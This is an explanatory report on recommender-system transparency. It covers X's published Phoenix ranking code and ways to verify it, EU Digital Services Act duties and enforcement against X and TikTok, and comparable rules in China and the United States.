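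Published source code doesn't reveal what a model has learned, because the same program can run models that have learned very different things. Suppose engineers trained one copy of Phoenix on people who mostly reply to insults and another on people who mostly reply to recipes. The first would favour insults and the second recipes, but their source code would be identical. The difference would be in the parameters, and interpreting those involves all the difficulties of interpreting activations.

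Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from a German media research institute, applies this to politics. It argues that Musk wouldn't have to tell programmers to favour the right if the model had learned that anger keeps people on the platform. A slant like the one in the 2023 experiment on X's feed could plausibly arise this way without anyone writing it into the code. But the code can't confirm this or rule it out, because it doesn't show what the model has learned.

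Researchers can experiment on the small Phoenix model released in May, which has two layers and represents posts and users with 256 numbers each. They could delete posts from a user's history and see how the predictions change, or train a sparse autoencoder on the activations. The results might not hold for the larger model that X uses.

The code still shows how the parts fit together. Phoenix scores each candidate independently, so adding a video of a street argument to the candidates would not change the scores of a cookery lesson and a football clip. If the lesson and the clip changed places, an outsider could look for the cause in the later steps, such as the limit on repeated authors. Many hand-written rules also remain in those steps, including the bonus for mutual follows and the help for small accounts, even if X has removed others elsewhere.

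### Is the published code the code that runs?

The published code is informative only if X's servers actually run it. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code without exception after a security review, and to invite third parties to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release was incomplete, since it left out the systems that use Grok to predict rule violations.

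X gave outside researchers early access, and they trained and ran Phoenix themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is evidence that the published code works, but it isn't the check that Musk promised, because it doesn't show what code X runs on its own computers.

Anyone with an account can run a weaker test by looking for behaviour that the code forbids. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code places suggestions of accounts to follow in sixth position and keeps only one branch of a conversation. If a feed repeatedly breaks these rules, either X is running different code or the reader has misunderstood the published version. A feed that follows them proves much less, because X could apply the same rules with different ranking weights.

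Auditors with access to X's servers could do better. X could save the inputs, settings and scores for a random sample of requests, and the auditors could run the published program on the same inputs and compare the results. Phoenix suits this test because each post's score can be recalculated separately. But the auditors would need the live model and users' private histories, and they would have to repeat the test often. In 2023 Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet the-algorithm received only two substantive updates over the next two and a half years.

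Cryptography could reduce the need to trust either the company or the auditors with private data. X would publish a commitment, a short string computed from the model's parameters. If X later changed any of the parameters, the string would no longer match. X could then give outsiders a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model had given a post its score for a particular request, without revealing the parameters or the user's history.

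The main cost is computing power. Producing such a proof takes far more calculation than scoring the post, and a feed has to load almost immediately, so proving every ranking as it happens would be impractical. X could instead record a commitment for each request and prove a random sample later. If it used different code for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

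1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A narrower exception would be much harder to catch. If X treated only one request in 100,000 differently, perhaps to hide a single politician's posts, reaching the same confidence would take about 300,000 proofs.

A proof would also cover only the calculation, not whether its inputs were correct. If Grok wrongly labelled a post as spam before ranking began, X could prove that it had applied its published rule correctly, but the author would still not know why her post was labelled as spam.

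## What must platforms disclose by law, and what has enforcement achieved?

X chose which code to publish, but the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) leaves companies less choice. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, called the DSA the most consequential attempt so far to rein in harms from recommender systems, since earlier debates had mostly been about which posts platforms take down. The article also said it was too early to celebrate, because regulators still had to put the law into practice.

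### What each duty covers

| Article | What the platform must do | Who learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the recommender's main parameters in plain language, and why some matter more than others | Everyone |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Users, by comparing the two |
| 34 | Assess the serious risks its service creates, including through its recommender, at least once a year | Regulators, and later the public |
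| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Regulators, and later the public |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance | Regulators, and later the public |
| 40 | Give regulators data and explanations, and give approved researchers data | Regulators and researchers |

Articles 34 to 40 apply only to very large platforms and search engines, while Article 27 covers all but the smallest online platforms. Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

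These duties don't require a platform to tell a user why it recommended a particular item. Article 17 comes closer for creators. A platform that demotes a post for breaking the law or the platform's own rules must tell the author and explain why. But it doesn't have to give an explanation when a post reaches few people because the ranking model predicted few replies.

Regulators can learn far more, because Article 40 of the DSA lets them require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. That could cover the ranking weights, the hand-written rules and the training objective, which outsiders can rarely see. But most of what regulators learn this way stays confidential, so the DSA could make a recommender much more transparent to officials but not to its users.

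### What a list of parameters leaves out

Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the main parameters to explain why the platform suggests certain information and to include at least the most significant criteria. The platform must also describe any options users have to change these parameters.

TikTok's help page *How TikTok recommends content* is a typical statement of this kind. It groups the factors into user interactions, such as likes and viewing; information about the content, such as sounds and hashtags; and information about the user, such as language and location. According to the page, interactions, which may include viewing time, generally count for more than the other factors.

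Article 27 doesn't clearly require platforms to disclose how much each signal affects recommendations or how long the effect lasts, and a user would need to know both to predict her feed. Suppose she has watched many videos about loneliness and presses "Not interested" to see fewer. If each video she watches to the end adds 0.02 to the topic's score and each press subtracts 0.10, five more viewings would cancel the press. If each press subtracts 0.30 instead, cancelling it would take fifteen. In either case, the company could truthfully state that viewing matters more than the button, because people watch far more videos than they reject.

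### The fine on X

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2025) reports that this was the first non-compliance decision under the law. The European Commission (2025) said it fined X because X deceived users with its paid blue checkmark, withheld information from its public record of advertisements, and shut out researchers.

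None of these grounds concerned ranking. The Commission objected to the checkmark because it misled people about who was behind an account. It made no finding about whether X promoted paying users' posts. The fine is therefore not evidence that X's feed was biased or that X had lied about how the feed worked.

One of the grounds for the Commission's fine against X, researchers' access to data, affects what outsiders can learn about ranking. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers could no longer get X's data independently, and that X's procedures for granting access were full of obstacles. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 to deal with the advertising record and researchers' access.

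The Commission has investigated X's recommender separately. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about the system and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to keep records of later changes. These documents could settle questions that the published code leaves open, but the public may never see them.

### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission directly challenged a recommender that relies on engagement for the first time. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it accused TikTok of a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

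This is a preliminary finding, not a ruling that TikTok broke the law. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, TikTok can reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform is built.

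The Commission alleges that TikTok breached Articles 34 and 35 by failing to assess and reduce a risk. Its evidence concerns both the feed's design and its effects. The Commission has not accused TikTok of hiding the reasons for recommendations from users, and a company could publish a perfect list of parameters and still face the same charge.

Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said their investigation obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, on the theory that harm comes from repetition. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

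That remark supports the case for judging outputs, at least for checking whether a feed keeps repeating a subject. But the Commission also believes that, inside the system, the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices. It suggests, among other changes, that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. That change could be a mistake if some other signal, such as repeated likes, caused most of the repetition. The test accounts that Mosnar and colleagues ran in 2025 also pointed to viewing as the strongest influence on TikTok's feed, though the evidence was weak. Since the Commission keeps its test methods secret, outsiders can't tell whether its claim comes from TikTok's documents or from experiments on the feed.

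### What TikTok's risk assessment measured

TikTok had already identified part of the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines. The company accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people even if every video follows the rules. But it gave one set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and contact with other users. It rated the whole category Medium-High before its safeguards and Medium after them, so readers can't tell how much the recommender contributed to either rating.

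The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to avoid showing similar videos one after another. The report doesn't state how much repetition they allow. TikTok could use the term for a limit of one video in five on a sensitive subject or for a limit of one in fifty. A person who watched 250 videos could see up to 50 on that subject under the first limit, but only five under the second.

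Isola also found that TikTok's evidence for the lower rating didn't measure the effects of dispersion or of the tools that users control. For dispersion, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up. For the user tools, it cited how many people had used them, which doesn't show whether their feeds changed.

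TikTok may have had a much better test available. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, cited by Martin, TikTok had kept a control group of about 10% of its users who didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how far the changes reduced repetition, though it couldn't establish what caused one person's death. Whether it is ethical to withhold a safety measure from some users is a separate question. Article 40 lets regulators demand explanations of how a company tested its recommender, so they could ask for results like these.

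The Commission concluded that the safeguards don't work well enough. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "Not interested" stops working after a while.

Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a report in a Hungarian business newspaper, points out that this was the Commission's fifth accusation against TikTok under the DSA and that none had yet led to a fine. The Commission can also close a case without a fine, as it did with its case on TikTok's advertising transparency in December 2025 after the company made binding commitments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, listed the highly personalised recommender as an addictive feature, along with autoplay and infinite scroll. By November, no case had forced TikTok to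 change how its feed ranks videos.

### What researchers have received

Article 40 lets researchers request data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts, or apply to a national regulator for approval to study internal data. The second option opened only in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

So far, the first route has led more visibly to disputes than to knowledge about ranking. The Commission has fined X and, in October 2025, issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data. The audits that have revealed most about how TikTok's and YouTube's feeds respond to users relied instead on test accounts, volunteers and records obtained under data protection law.

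Even with access to public data, researchers could not answer many questions about why a video was recommended. A count of two million views doesn't show who received the video, which candidates it was ranked above or what the model predicted. Internal data could include all of this. With a log of candidates and scores for a sample of requests, researchers could test whether viewing time outweighs "Not interested" without creating fake accounts.

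### Rules in China and the United States

China's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, in force since March 2022, impose similar duties. Companies must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations or choose a version that doesn't use their personal characteristics. They must also let users select or delete the labels the system uses to describe them. The requirement to offer an opt-out applies to companies of every size, whereas Article 38 of the DSA covers only very large ones.

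Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities and submit a self-assessment. As in Europe, officials can learn more than users do. But the Chinese rules also require companies to promote officially approved values, so government priorities affect what the feed recommends. A disclosure that lists only the user's behaviour and the properties of the videos would omit this reason.

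The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states have passed disclosure laws. A 2021 Texas law, HB 20, requires large social media companies to disclose how they select and promote content and how they use ranking algorithms. A federal court blocked the law that December, and in 2024 the Supreme Court returned the case to the lower courts without settling it. A Minnesota law with a start date of July 2025 requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and how those assessments affect ranking. This requirement is more specific than Article 27's because it concerns whether a platform ranks by anything besides engagement.

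Other state laws restrict feeds instead of requiring platforms to explain them. In the week of the TikTok findings, Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a law that bans platforms from giving users under 16 access to potentially addictive features.

### Trade secrets, gaming and weak audits

Companies object that disclosure would give away valuable work to competitors. The DSA partly accommodates this objection by letting a platform ask a regulator to change a researcher's request that would expose trade secrets, and remove confidential information from the reports it publishes. The objection is strongest for trained models and the data behind them, which are expensive to produce, and weaker for a table of ranking weights. X published its weights in August 2026 but withheld the model in use, and a competitor with different users and predictions could do little with those weights. The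 objection also doesn't apply to disclosure to an inspector who must keep the information confidential.

The fear that people will exploit published rules is better founded. With X's August weights, raising the predicted chance that a viewer copies a post's link by half a percentage point adds

20 × 0.005 = 0.10

to its score. A like has a weight of 0.5, so raising the predicted chance of a like would have the same effect only if it rose by 20 percentage points. A spammer who read this might set up accounts to copy links. He would still have to fool the model into predicting more copying by real viewers, but he would know where to begin. X gave a similar reason for withholding its systems for detecting rule violations.

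Commission officials also used this argument when they told journalists that their test methods had to stay secret so that platforms couldn't game them. Casper and colleagues warned that developers could do the same if they knew which cases an auditor would check. This risk is a good reason to keep particular tests and spam filters secret, but it doesn't justify hiding whether viewing time outweighs a user's explicit request. Nobody can evade a safety rule by learning that, and professional marketers can work out much of it by experiment, while ordinary creators rely on rumour.

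Critics of the DSA's yearly audits worry that they will be superficial, because the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The law requires the auditor to be independent and grants a right of access to the platform's data. But even an independent auditor can set too easy a test, such as checking only whether TikTok has dispersion models, which it does. Isola argues that Article 35 requires a test of outcomes, such as how often and for how long people keep receiving recommendations that are harmful through repetition. An auditor could compare these outcomes for users with and without the safeguard, a test that would be much harder for a platform to pass with paperwork.

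### User control or limits on the feed

In October 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued for giving users control over their feeds instead of banning personalised ones. This position has some support from a survey by Milli and colleagues, in which Twitter users slightly preferred their ranked timeline overall, though not its political posts. A ban would remove recommendations that people welcome as well as ones they regret.

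Control helps only if people use it and it works. The European Parliament describes the option without profiling as one of the DSA's main changes for very large platforms, but Világgazdaság, relaying a report by Politico, quotes an official who said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. On X, about a quarter of participants in the 2023 feed experiment were already using the chronological feed, but they were not a representative sample, and the alternatives differ because X's chronological feed still consists of accounts the user has chosen. The low figure for TikTok may mean that people like personalised videos, that few know about the option, or that the alternative is dull, so it doesn't show that users are content with the way TikTok personalises their feeds.

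The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly ask for, though it could continue to personalise the feed. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

The rule's effect would depend much on how "alone" is interpreted. A platform that gave engagement 99% of the weight in its score and children's survey answers 1% would no longer rely on engagement alone, but hardly any child's feed would change. To enforce the rule usefully, a regulator would have to know the weights, or change the survey answers on some accounts and see whether the recommendations change.
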